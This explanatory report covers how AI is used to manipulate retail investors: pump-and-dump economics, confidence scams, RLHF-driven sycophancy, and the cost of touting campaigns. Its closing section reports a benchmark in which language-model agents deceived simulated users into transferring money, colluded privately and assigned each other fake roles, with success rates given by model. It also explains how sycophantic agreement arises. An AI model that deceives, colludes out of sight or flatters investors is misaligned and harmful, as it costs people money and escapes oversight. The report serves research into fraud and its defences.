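# AI-generated persuasion and manipulation of retail investors

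## What is investor manipulation, and where does AI come in?

Investor manipulation means getting people to put money into an investment by bypassing or weakening their judgement. Manipulators usually target retail investors, private individuals who invest their own money, rather than funds, banks and professional traders. The practice is far older than computers, but AI software can now write the sales pitch, imitate the expert who delivers it, and answer the investor's questions afterwards.

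Retail investors are a large group with, on average, limited knowledge of investing. *Investors in the United States* (Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 34% of US adults hold stocks, bonds, funds or other securities outside retirement accounts. The 2,861 investors surveyed correctly answered an average of 5.3 out of 11 questions about investing. Half did not appear to recognise the warning signs of fraud, such as the promise of a "guaranteed, risk-free 25 percent annual return". Yet 89% believed that nobody had ever targeted them with an investment scam, which Lin and colleagues find hard to reconcile with how common such pitches are online. Among investors under 35, 61% base decisions on recommendations from social media personalities, and 62% feel they must take big risks to reach their financial goals.

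### The schemes

Touting means promoting a security (a share, a bond or a similar tradable claim) or a crypto token to the public. The promoter often receives undisclosed pay or holds the asset and intends to sell it. For example, a video host is touting if they urge followers to buy shares in a small mining company without disclosing that the company pays for each video. This is touting even if the company is real and financially sound.

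In a pump-and-dump, the organisers buy an asset, promote it to raise the price, and sell to the people they attracted. For example, a group might buy a token at one cent, spend a weekend spreading a false rumour that a big exchange will list it, and sell at five cents to people who believe the rumour. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the stock version in *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams*: fraudsters make false and misleading statements to create a buying frenzy, then sell their shares at other investors' expense.

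A ramp-and-dump is a slower pump-and-dump in which the organisers control most of a small stock's tradable shares and recruit buyers through chat groups. The FBI's *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs* (2025) describes how advertisements or messages draw people into an "investment club" on a messaging app, where some members may be bots or fake accounts. The organisers encourage members to buy over several weeks or months, then sell their own shares. A retired teacher might join such a club, buy its recommended stock at $2 and again at $4, watch it reach $6, and find it at 40 cents the next morning. By July 2025, complaints to the FBI mentioning this kind of fraud had risen by at least 300% on 2024.

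An investment confidence scam builds trust over weeks and then takes deposits on a fake trading platform, where no real trades occur. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how the crypto version usually works. The scammers make contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon move the conversation to a messaging service, where they often introduce the victim to a group of supposed insiders. The victim sends cryptocurrency to the platform and sees fake profits, and the scammers offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the scammers charge "taxes" and "fees" and then disappear.

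The two schemes differ in what the investor ends up holding. The teacher in the investment club owns real shares, bought at an inflated price, and can sell them for whatever they still fetch. Those trades also leave a trail in market data. The person with the fake app owns no asset, so there is no market price, and the "profits" are numbers that a scammer put on a screen. The two schemes can look much alike to the victim until the end, since both may start with the same sort of advertisement and chat group.

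### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Trying to change what an investor does can be legitimate, as when a broker shows a client a company's accounts and argues that its shares are cheap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines persuasion broadly as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion, the more benign kind, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny.

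On one definition, manipulation is the harmful subset of persuasion. The manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

An analyst's note on a small stock that sets out the company's revenue, its debts and the analyst's own holding is rational persuasion, even if the forecast turns out wrong. In a chat group about the same stock, forty members might cheer every purchase while the leader gives newcomers ten minutes to decide. This can be manipulation even if every member is real and every statement is true, because newcomers are swayed by time pressure and social proof (the impression that many others are buying and profiting) rather than reasons. If the leader runs the forty accounts, it is also deception.

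Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome, and they measure both in an experiment that covers finance among other subjects. Manipulation always fails to respect a person's own deliberation, but it costs them money only if it works and leads to a bad choice. If a tout manipulates an investor into buying a stock that then happens to rise, the investor loses no money, but the tout has still failed to respect their deliberation.

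Investor manipulation is distinct from market manipulation, the finance term for interfering with the price of an asset. A pump-and-dump involves both, since the organisers manipulate investors to move a price.

### Language models and the habit of agreeing

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write and converse. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are AI assistants, which are general chatbots built on language models. Their makers do not sell them as financial advisers. An AI adviser is any AI system that gives a person investment recommendations, whether or not the law treats its provider as an adviser. A deepfake is AI-made video, image or audio that imitates a real person, such as a fake clip of a famous fund manager praising a stock.

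Developers first train a language model to continue text. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second system, the reward model, learns from these picks to score answers, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. This process, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one possible source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, the reward model can learn to give agreement a high score.

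Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In an idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. Suppose an investor asks about a doubtful fund that a relative strongly recommends. Before this training, the model would call the fund a good idea 40% of the time and object otherwise. If agreement earns a reward of 1, objection earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 64%. If the model would originally have agreed only 1% of the time, the same training raises the rate to just under 3%.

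The reward has to favour agreement, and the model has to be undecided enough for the reward to change its answer. The mathematics suggests where to look for this effect in investing, though applying it there is very speculative. A model has firm grounds for rejecting a guaranteed 25% return. It has weaker grounds for rejecting a plan to put half of one's savings into a single promising biotech company, so a bias towards agreement could affect its answer more. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that none of the seven models tested endorsed a fraudulent investment when first asked, which is consistent with the first, easier case.

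People may reward agreement less than the usual account of sycophancy implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference also appeared where the user's claim was valid, so agreeing was right.

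When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators in Community Alignment, a collection covering five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. It therefore matters a good deal whose approval a developer collects for training. Training is not the only source of the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when a profile of the user came directly before the question, which is a reason for caution about assistants that remember their users.

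### How AI reaches an investor's money

AI can cost investors money in three ways. Promoters can use it to write their pitches, they can use it as a selling point, or it can give investors bad advice directly.

When a tout uses AI to write, the underlying scheme is an old one. According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. Investment clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures. Investors may never learn that AI was involved.

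When AI is the selling point, the promoter wants the investor to notice it. The SEC warns of chat-group leaders who promote an "AI trading node" or an algorithm that supposedly picks winning stocks. The system need not exist, because a convincing dashboard on a web page is enough to exploit AI's reputation. A scheme can also use AI to make its promotions. In its Morocoin case, the SEC alleges that deepfake advertisements led people to groups offering tips from AI "signals".

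An AI assistant can give an investor bad advice directly, even if no tout is involved and nobody profits from the loss. When asked about a plan, it may invent a fact, omit a warning, or agree when it should object. This doesn't fit neatly under the DeepMind definition of manipulation, which requires someone to subvert the target's reasoning deliberately, because a sycophantic answer can be a by-product of training. But such an answer can still weaken an investor's reasoning by repeating their own opinion when they wanted a second one.

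### The scale of losses and of AI use

Consumers reported losing $7.9 billion to investment scams in 2025, according to US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) testimony to Congress in March 2026. That is about half of the $15.9 billion they reported losing to all types of fraud. The FBI recorded $8.65 billion in investment fraud losses for the same year across 72,984 complaints, or roughly $118,500 per complaint. The two totals can't be added together because the agencies' data overlap, according to AARP, an association for older Americans. Both totals also understate actual losses. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, FTC official Lois Greisman says reported losses are just a fraction of the real ones because many victims never report.

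Crypto investment fraud accounts for most of the losses in the FBI's figures, at $7.2 billion. Investment club scams, the category closest to ramp-and-dump, account for about $160 million and 1,600 complaints. The true gap is probably narrower, because victims of a fake platform eventually find out, but people who lose money on a pumped stock may think they made a bad trade and never report it.

None of these totals isolates AI's share. The FTC's testimony gives no breakdown by AI, and the FBI's "AI related" label means only that a complaint mentions AI. There were 4,356 such investment complaints in 2025, with losses of $632 million, about 7% of the investment total. The FBI takes the small share as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the count could also be too high, because a victim of a fake "AI trading" platform may well mention AI even if the scammers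 used none. The $632 million therefore reflects what victims noticed or were told, and AI's actual contribution could be higher or lower.

Survey estimates of how many investors use AI vary widely, mostly because the surveys cover different groups and use different questions. In *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025), a survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries for the trading platform eToro, 19% said they use AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier. The American figure was 30%, according to eToro's *US Retail Investors Flock to AI Tools* (2025). International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports a 2026 figure of 23% for Britain, from research by the asset manager Fidelity International. The AMF, France's markets regulator, reported in June 2026 that 8% of people who hold investment products frequently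 use AI to guide or change their investments, and another 33% do so occasionally.

Other American surveys suggest lighter use. YouGov found in June 2026 that 14% of investors without a financial adviser use AI to learn about investments, rising to 25% in Generation Z. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) reports Gallup's spring poll, in which about one in five of those who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI. *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (Verasight, 2026) found that 11% of adults had researched investment options with AI, but only 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned. One in five is a reasonable working figure for the share of investors who use AI to help choose investments, though it is quite uncertain.

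Use is much higher among young beginners. In July 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Of all respondents, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI's output, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. About a third expected official compensation if the advice went wrong, but users of general-purpose chatbots would not get it.

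## How does a pump-and-dump make money, and who loses?

The promotion in a pump-and-dump adds nothing to the value of the company or token, so the organisers' gain has to come from other traders, mostly those who buy late.

### The stages of a scheme

The organisers first choose an asset that few people trade. They buy it gradually, because one large order would raise the price before they had finished. Once they hold enough, they start the promotion and sell as the price rises. When there are no more new buyers, the price falls, often to roughly where it began.

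In an SEC case from 2000, these stages took only two days. *Spam Works* (Frieder and Zittrain, 2007) describes how Jonathan Lebed would buy between 17% and 46% of a stock's trading volume for the day and send mass emails touting it that same day. He then placed orders to sell in the next session, by which time he expected his readers' buying to have raised the price.

At any moment, only a limited number of a stock's shares are on offer near the current price. A $20,000 purchase uses up little of that supply in a large company, but in a stock that trades $5,000 worth a day, it exhausts the lowest-priced offers, and the buyer has to pay more and more for the rest. A few hundred readers eager to buy can therefore move the price of a thinly traded stock a long way.

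Without new buyers, the organisers' own selling would drive the price down and wipe out their profit. Promotion therefore has to attract enough buyers for the organisers to sell to, as well as raise the price. Frieder and Zittrain think much of the stock spam they studied served to bring in these buyers, since prices had often started to rise before the heaviest emailing.

An asset can also be too thinly traded to pump profitably. *A new wolf in town?* (Dhawan and Putniņš, 2020) studied 355 crypto pumps on two exchanges and sorted coins into quarters by number of trades. Pumps were most likely in the second-quietest quarter, where the odds were 3.6 times those in the busiest. In the quietest quarter, the odds were 42% lower than in the busiest, probably because organisers could not buy enough to make the effort worthwhile.

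### A worked example

Suppose an organiser picks a small mining company whose shares cost 20 cents. Over six weeks she buys 200,000 shares. Her buying nudges the price up, so she pays an average of 25 cents a share, or $50,000 in total. She spends another $10,000 on promotion. The price peaks at 65 cents, and she sells on the way up and down, at an average of 45 cents.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sale proceeds (200,000 shares at 45 cents) | $90,000 |
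| Purchase cost (200,000 shares at 25 cents) | −$50,000 |
| Promotion | −$10,000 |
| Organiser's profit | $30,000 |

A late buyer spends $2,400 on 4,000 shares at 60 cents each. A week later the price is back at 20 cents and the shares are worth $800, so he has lost $1,600, two-thirds of his money. If he bought his shares from someone who had paid 35 cents, some of the money he lost went to that person rather than to the organiser.

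The organiser made a good profit even though she sold well below the peak. Her profit also depends on the cost of promotion, and she would only have broken even if she had spent $40,000 on it. Cheaper promotion raises the profit on a scheme like this and also makes smaller schemes worth running. An organiser who could gain $8,000 from trading a stock would lose money if promotion cost $10,000, but would make $7,500 if it cost $500.

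### Stock spam and the falling cost of touting

Mass email already made touting much cheaper once. By the mid-2000s, spammers were sending messages through millions of virus-infected home computers at very little cost to themselves. Stock touting suited this method well because readers buy through their own brokers and never have to reply to the sender or pay them, which makes the sender hard to trace.

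Frieder and Zittrain searched 1.8 million junk emails for stock touts and matched them with prices and trading volumes from January 2004 to July 2005. They found more than 500 touted stocks, all on Pink Sheets, a US quotation system that listed small companies and set no listing standards of its own. They compared these with 525 Pink Sheets stocks that were not touted in their sample.

The emails increased trading in the touted stocks. The most actively traded stock in the sample was one of the touted group 70% of the time on days with touting, compared with 4% on days without it. Someone who bought on the day of heaviest touting and sold two days after the touting ended lost about 5.5% on average, before brokerage fees. For stocks with above-average touting, a spammer who bought the day before the emails began and sold on the heaviest day would have made 4.29%, before transaction costs.

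Frieder and Zittrain paired each touted stock with a small NASDAQ stock that had risen by a similar amount, and the touted stocks did significantly worse afterwards. This suggests that spammers weren't simply picking stocks that had already risen and were due to fall back. The spammers' profits are less certain. Nobody could see what they held, so the 4.29% is the return on a hypothetical trade.

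Missing prices are a common problem in this kind of research. In a similar study of emails from 2005, Böhme and Holz had to cut their sample from 391 stocks to 111 for lack of data, according to Frieder and Zittrain.

These schemes were small, with less than $100,000 at stake in a typical round of spam. The messages were crude, and in many of them the sender admitted in the fine print to having a financial interest or planning to sell, but enough people bought anyway. Touting could be profitable without being very persuasive, as long as it was cheap and reached many people.

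### Who buys touted stocks

Much of the research on stock manipulation relies on cases that regulators chose to pursue. A leading example is Aggarwal and Wu's 2006 study of SEC litigation, which covers 142 pump-and-dumps over eleven years. They found that prices, trading volume and volatility rise during a scheme and that thinly traded stocks are the usual targets. But prosecuted cases may not be typical. Dhawan and Putniņš cite an estimate that only 0.3% of manipulation is prosecuted.

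Leuz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Falls Prey to the Wolf of Wall Street?*, looked for 470 pump-and-dump schemes in the trading records of more than 110,000 customers of a major German bank. Nearly 8% of active retail investors had bought into at least one, and they lost nearly 30% on average. That is far more than the 5.5% loss from stock spam, but the spam figure covers only a few days, whereas many stock schemes run for months.

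Leuz and colleagues found that investors' existing holdings and past trading explained participation better than demographics did. This counts against the idea that victims mainly belong to one demographic group, such as the elderly. The study also found several distinct kinds of participant, including speculative day traders who, in their view, should not count as victims. Other investors may suffer more than the immediate loss, since the study found longer-lasting effects on participants.

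### Crypto pumps, second by second

Crypto pumps are much faster, and many organisers announce them openly. The organiser of a "pump group" on the messaging app Telegram tells members the date, time and exchange in advance but keeps the name of the coin secret. At the set time, the organiser posts the name, often as an image that is hard for software to read, and members rush to buy.

*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2019) follows one such pump trade by trade. On 14 November 2018, at least four Telegram channels told their members to buy BVB, a dormant coin named after a German football club. The first purchase came within a second of the first announcement. The price more than tripled and peaked after 18 seconds. One channel posted the coin's name 19 seconds after the fastest channel, so members who relied on it were buying at the top. Within three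 and a half minutes, the price was below its starting point.

The largest of the four channels had more than 12,000 members, yet the whole event involved only 322 trades. Xu and Livshits conclude that most members either just watch or have learned how hard it is to profit. Those who traded bought more of the coin than they sold, so many were probably left with coins they couldn't sell.

Li, Shin and Wang (2024), in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, measured how returns depended on when people bought. They examined 500 pumps on three conventional exchanges and 1,496 on PancakeSwap, a decentralised exchange whose trades appear on a public ledger. On the conventional exchanges, people who bought in the ten minutes before the announcement could make up to 17.7% on average. Those who bought in the first ten seconds after it could make at most 6.5%. Buyers in the next ten seconds had to sell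 almost immediately to profit, and later buyers lost money on average.

These are estimates of what traders could have achieved, because conventional exchanges do not reveal who made each trade. On PancakeSwap, Li and colleagues could follow individual wallets. Early purchases there returned 152% on average, and purchases up to 30 seconds after the announcement were still profitable on average. But when returns were calculated by investor instead of by purchase, those who bought in the first 20 seconds lost 9.5% on average, and those who bought later, about 95% of the cases, lost 41%.

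Organisers give some members the asset's name early, through premium memberships that they sell or award for recruiting. One channel, Mega Pump Group, gave members who had recruited four people a head start of half a second, and those who had recruited fifty a head start of 3.5 seconds. Even a short head start is valuable because the price can peak in 18 seconds, and offering it as a reward encourages members to advertise for the organiser.

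### What the organisers earn

Dhawan and Putniņš estimate that organisers made $6.04 million from 355 pumps, or about $17,000 per pump. This could be too high, because they count all purchases in the two hours before an announcement as the organisers' own. Li and colleagues estimate that insiders made about one bitcoin (then worth around $10,000) per pump on conventional exchanges and about $1,300 per pump on PancakeSwap. Xu and Livshits estimate $1.1 million across 348 pumps, or roughly $3,200 per pump.

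The averages hide large differences between exchanges, as a breakdown of Xu and Livshits's estimates shows.

| Exchange | Pumps | Organisers' total profit (bitcoin) | Profit per pump (bitcoin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | 51 | 148.97 | 2.92 |
| Cryptopia | 180 | 44.09 | 0.24 |
| Yobit | 102 | 5.54 | 0.05 |
| Bittrex | 15 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

Binance, by far the largest of the four exchanges, hosted 15% of the pumps but produced 75% of the profit. A typical pump on Yobit earned its organisers only about $310 at the average bitcoin price of the period. With margins that small, the cost of finding and managing a crowd can easily determine whether a pump is worth running.

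### How far prices move

Estimates of the price rise vary widely. Dhawan and Putniņš found an average rise of 65% between the announcement and the peak. Li and colleagues found an average rise of more than 25% in their sample of conventional exchanges. In *The Economics of Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes*, Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues gathered nearly 5,000 pumps from Telegram and Discord, another chat platform, over about six months of 2018. The median rise was only 5.1% on Telegram and 3.5% on Discord.

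Most of the gap probably comes from which pumps each team included and how it measured prices. Dhawan and Putniņš measured each pump to its own peak, and 291 of their 355 pumps took place on Yobit, which lists many tiny coins. When they aligned the pumps by announcement time, the average peaked at about 40%. Hamrick and colleagues included many failed pumps and used prices averaged across exchanges at five-minute intervals, which blurs a spike that lasts seconds on a single exchange. The 65% is a fair figure for openly announced pumps of small coins, but not for crypto promotion in general.

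In all the studies, pumps moved the prices of obscure coins more than those of well-known ones. In the Telegram data, the median rise was 4.8% for the 75 largest coins and 19% for coins ranked below 500.

Studies disagree on where prices end up after a pump. Dhawan and Putniņš found that prices returned to their earlier level within a day or two, with no significant lasting change. Hamrick and colleagues found a median fall of about 40% from the price before the pump. The first result is the better guide, because Hamrick and colleagues used the lowest price in the following 48 hours, at a time when the whole market was falling. Both results imply heavy losses for people who bought near the peak.

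People who never join a pump may lose too. In November 2017 the exchange Bittrex threatened to close the accounts of anyone who took part in pumps. Li and colleagues compared prices a week before and a week after the announcement, and found that coins listed on Bittrex gained 15.1% relative to similar coins listed elsewhere. In October 2018 another exchange, Yobit, announced that it would pump coins itself, at random. Prices of its coins fell by 12% to 16% relative to similar ones. These results suggest that ordinary investors avoid markets where pumps are common, which lowers prices for everyone holding coins there. But each estimate rests on a single event, and the Bittrex ban came in the middle of a crypto boom.

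### Why people join a pump they know about

It is easy to see why someone would buy a stock after reading a false story about it. It is harder to see why anyone would join a channel with "pump" in its name. Dhawan and Putniņš use a simple model to show that the average member should expect to lose. Each purchase raises the price by an amount $\beta$, and each sale lowers it by the same amount. The organisers buy $M$ units before the announcement, each member then buys one unit, and finally everyone sells in random order. The average member's expected profit is

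$$-\frac{\beta(M+2)}{2}$$

The average member always loses money. Suppose a coin starts at 5 dollars and each unit bought or sold moves the price by 20 cents. The organisers buy 10 units, which raises the price to 7 dollars, and then 100 members buy one unit each, which raises it to 27. When everyone sells, the price returns to 5. The average member loses 1.20 dollars. Together the members lose 120 dollars, of which 100 goes to the organisers (before their own trading costs) and 20 goes on the cost of trading. Fast members can still profit, but only because slow ones lose more.

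Overconfidence may be one reason people join anyway. A member who believes they can sell closer to the peak than most will expect to profit. The model implies that people need less overconfidence to join when the coin is thinly traded and the crowd is large, because the peak is then higher and even a small imagined advantage in timing seems valuable.

The other explanation is that some people like to gamble. A long series of pumps can resemble a lottery, even though the gains and losses in a single pump are roughly symmetrical. Dhawan and Putniņš give the example of a gambler who starts with $6, gives too much weight to small chances of a big win, and plans to keep playing until reaching $245 or losing everything. Their formula puts the chance of reaching $245 at about 0.9%, so the gambler ends up with about $2.26 on average. People who enjoy long shots may still find that bet attractive.

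The data fit both explanations, overconfidence and gambling. Dhawan and Putniņš used a group's recent pump returns as a proxy for its members' overconfidence. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with 38% more trading in the next pump. They used the daily takings of Bitcoin gambling sites as a proxy for interest in gambling, and the same increase there was associated with 24% more trading. Neither proxy is very direct, though, because a group whose last two pumps went well may attract more attention even if its members are no more overconfident.

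In Li and colleagues' wallet data, people who traded often, a common sign of overconfidence, were more likely to join pumps. So were people who favoured very low-priced coins, a common sign of a taste for gambling. Slow buyers who had made a profit seem to have mistaken luck for skill. They were 14 percentage points more likely to join the same channel's next pump, when the usual rate was about 10%. They then lost more on average than slow buyers who had lost the first time, mainly because more of them came back.

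Even so, openly announced pumps attract few people. Only 0.072% of PancakeSwap investors joined one in an average month.

### When a better lie helps the organisers

Members of an open pump group know that the organisers are manipulating the price, but the organisers still mislead them about the odds. On conventional exchanges, groups that named a target return promised 212% on average, several times the typical rise. After a pump, organisers usually post the starting and peak prices but tend to leave out how quickly the peak came, which makes it look as if members could have earned the whole difference.

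The organisers rarely lie about the coin. Dhawan and Putniņš read the messages from 70 randomly chosen pumps and found no suggestion that the coin was undervalued. A more convincing story about the coin's prospects would probably add little, because members are betting on each other's behaviour. A tool that recruited more members, or exaggerated past winnings more convincingly, would be more useful to the organisers.

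In 27 of the 70 pumps, the organisers urged members to hold their coins for longer so that outsiders would have time to buy. Xu and Livshits describe organisers telling members to promote the coin on social media and in the exchange's own chat box. People who see those posts may not know that a pump is under way, so they need some other reason to buy.

Disguised pumps may also be far more common than open ones. Hamrick and colleagues classed only 12% of the Telegram pumps they found as obvious. The other 88% came from channels that mostly avoided the word "pump" and instead named a coin and target prices, often with some news. The "news" that pump organisers spread was usually a rumour that later proved false, and often a lazy one, such as a message that good news was coming soon. The researchers judged each channel by hand, so some of the less obvious ones may have been giving ordinary trading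 tips. Even if only half were pumps, most organisers were relying on buyers who did not fully understand what they were joining.

A believable lie is worth much more in disguised schemes, including stock schemes that depend on false claims about a company, than in openly announced ones. Dhawan and Putniņš found that in openly announced cryptocurrency pumps, 1% more trading by participants was associated with 0.96% more profit for the organisers. Part of that link may be mechanical, since both measures depend on how heavily people trade the coin. If the link held for disguised schemes, a story that brought in twice as much buying would nearly double the organisers' profit.

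## Which parts of a touting campaign can AI take over?

A touting campaign involves finding targets, writing posts, posing as satisfied members, holding private conversations and timing the sale. Before language models, some of these tasks took too many hours to do on a large scale, while others depended more on money or on winning people's trust. A language model mainly saves labour, so it should help most with the tasks that took too many hours.

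### Labour, trust and money

Finding likely buyers to approach individually used to take a lot of labour, which stock spammers avoided by emailing everybody. A language model can read large numbers of public posts and pick out people who talk about speculative stocks. This is useful because, as Leuz and colleagues found, past trading predicts who joins a pump better than demographics do. Organisers who recruit through advertisements gain less, since advertising platforms already do the targeting and still charge for it.

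Writing the messages was seldom the main obstacle to a touting campaign. One crude email could go to millions of readers, and laboratory evidence suggests that a pump-and-dump needs little text. CRA's *Insider Trading Market Manipulation Literature Watch 2025Q4* (2026), a consultancy's digest of new research, summarises an experiment by Kluger and Saglam in which people traded with each other and could post anonymous messages that simply predicted a fall, no change or a rise in the price. Participants ran pump-and-dumps in about 38% of trading rounds. These were usually profitable for traders with inside knowledge of the asset, but deception by uninformed traders generally was not.

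Getting an audience is harder than writing for one. A language model can write posts for a new account, but the account still starts with no followers. CRA also summarises a study by Cumming and Tran of more than 3,800 small US stocks, in which 1% more followers was associated with about 0.1% more profit for manipulators. If that held over a wide range, ten times as many followers would mean only about 26% more profit.

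AI probably saves the most labour in posing as many satisfied members. A person running a chat group with forty fake investors has to remember what each one has said about their job, family and profits, and keep them all talking. A language model can do this for all forty at once. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* reports a warning that anyone with a laptop or phone can use AI bots for free to spread misinformation about markets. A group like this one still costs money, because the organisers need forty working accounts and have to replace any that the platform closes.

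Private conversations also took a lot of labour. A scammer who chats with each victim for weeks can handle only a limited number at once, and a language model removes most of that limit. It helps less with gaining victims' trust, because someone about to invest a large sum may ask for a phone call or proof of identity, and the organisers then need a person, a deepfake or forged documents.

Timing the sale depends mostly on money, and ordinary trading software can already place the orders. AI could cut the $10,000 that the organiser in the mining company example spent on promotion, but she would still need $50,000 to buy the shares. An investment confidence scam doesn't require the organiser to buy shares, so AI can reduce a larger part of its costs.

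### When a campaign pays

A campaign makes a profit when

$$N \times c \times s \times k > C$$

where $N$ is the number of people contacted, $c$ is the conversion rate (the fraction who invest), $s$ is the average stake, $k$ is the share of each stake that the organisers capture, and $C$ is the cost of the campaign. If the cost is $v$ for each person contacted, the organisers break even at a conversion rate of $v/(sk)$.

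Take some invented numbers. Each buyer invests $1,000, and the organisers capture 30% of it, or $300. If people hold the conversations, their time costs $15 per contact, so the organisers break even when 5% of contacts invest. If a language model can do the work for 30 cents per contact, they break even at 0.1%, or one person in a thousand. With 10,000 contacts, the results look like this:

| Who holds the conversations | Conversion rate | Buyers | Organisers' takings | Cost | Profit |
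|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6% | 600 | $180,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| People | 2% | 200 | $60,000 | $150,000 | −$90,000 |
| Language model | 2% | 200 | $60,000 | $3,000 | $57,000 |
| Language model | 0.5% | 50 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |

The campaign earns more with the language model, which persuades 2% of people, than with the human team, which persuades 6%. AI can therefore make touting more profitable even if it is less persuasive than a person.

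Cheaper conversations also make small investors worth pursuing. If the average stake were $50, the organisers would take $15 from each buyer. They would break even with a human team only if every contact invested, but with a language model they would need only 2% to invest.

When conversation is cheap, other costs matter more. If advertisements and accounts add $2 per contact, the break-even rate rises from 5% to 5.7% for the human team and from 0.1% to about 0.8% for the language model. The campaign in the last row would then lose $8,000. Making fake accounts and advertisements more expensive could therefore hurt AI-run campaigns a good deal.

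Organisers of a pump-and-dump probably capture a smaller fraction of buyers' money as the pump grows, because they hold a limited number of shares. Once they have sold them all, later buyers' money goes to other sellers. Investment confidence scams that use fake trading platforms have no such limit, since the scammers can keep nearly all of every deposit. Cheaper conversation with victims should therefore benefit these scams more than pump-and-dumps.

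### A simulated fraud ring

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can run a campaign from the first post to the payment. They used MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench, a simulated social network of AI agents, which are language models set up to take actions over many steps. In this case, the agents could post, comment and send messages.

The main version has 100 simulated users and 10 fraud agents. Each user is a language model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, with an assigned age, gender and personality. Users can talk to each other, transfer money, click links and hand over personal information. The fraud agents are instructed to get as many users as possible to transfer money. These agents can recognise each other's posts, plan together in private, and share notes on what has worked.

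The benchmark covers 28 kinds of fraud, including lottery, charity and romance scams. Only 300 of its 2,800 ready-made posts concern investments, and it has no market in which to pump an asset. It therefore tests online fraud in general more than touting.

Ren and colleagues report two success rates. One is the share of private conversations between a fraud agent and a user that end in fraud. The other is the share of all users defrauded by the end, which also depends on how many people the fraud agents reach.

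| Model running the fraud agents | Users defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (without extended reasoning) | 17% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11.1% |

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models defrauded only 2% to 4% of users. More capable models were generally better at fraud, but the relationship was weak, and o4-mini defrauded only 6% despite ranking first on the study's own combined measure of capability. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are a poor guide to newer ones.

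Small differences between models in the table mean little because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives DeepSeek-V3's figure for users defrauded as 11%, 12% or 15% in different places, and Claude 4 Sonnet's as 17% or 11%. DeepSeek-R1's lead is much too large to be explained by these inconsistencies.

DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in a smaller share of its private conversations than Claude 4 Sonnet but defrauded more than twice as many users. It wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with GPT-4o's 193. The simulated network favoured recent activity, so frequent posting and commenting kept the fraudulent posts in front of users. Posting a lot wasn't enough on its own, since Qwen-2.5-72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 and defrauded only 2% of users.

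The DeepSeek-R1 agents defrauded far more users when they could collude. When Ren and colleagues stopped them from sharing information and planning privately, the share of users defrauded fell from 41% to 17%, and the success rate in private conversations fell from 60.2% to 35%. A colluding lead agent would assign roles to the others, such as a relative or an official, to make the story more believable. Two or more DeepSeek-R1 agents privately approached the same user in 41% of cases, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V3.

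Other models worked together less well. Their most common failures were repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, and drifting from the task. GPT-4o repeated steps in 70% of the samples that Ren and colleagues examined, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-R1. A human organiser who used a weaker model would probably have to supervise it.

Longer conversations also worked better. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8% of its conversations within five rounds of messages, 26.5% within ten and 60.2% within forty. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 10.2% within five rounds to 76.5% within forty. Some increase was inevitable because these figures are cumulative. For DeepSeek-R1, making conversations eight times as long brought less than six times the success, so a person with plenty of contacts would do better to keep each conversation short. A language model can continue at very little extra cost,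 which makes long conversations a more practical tactic.

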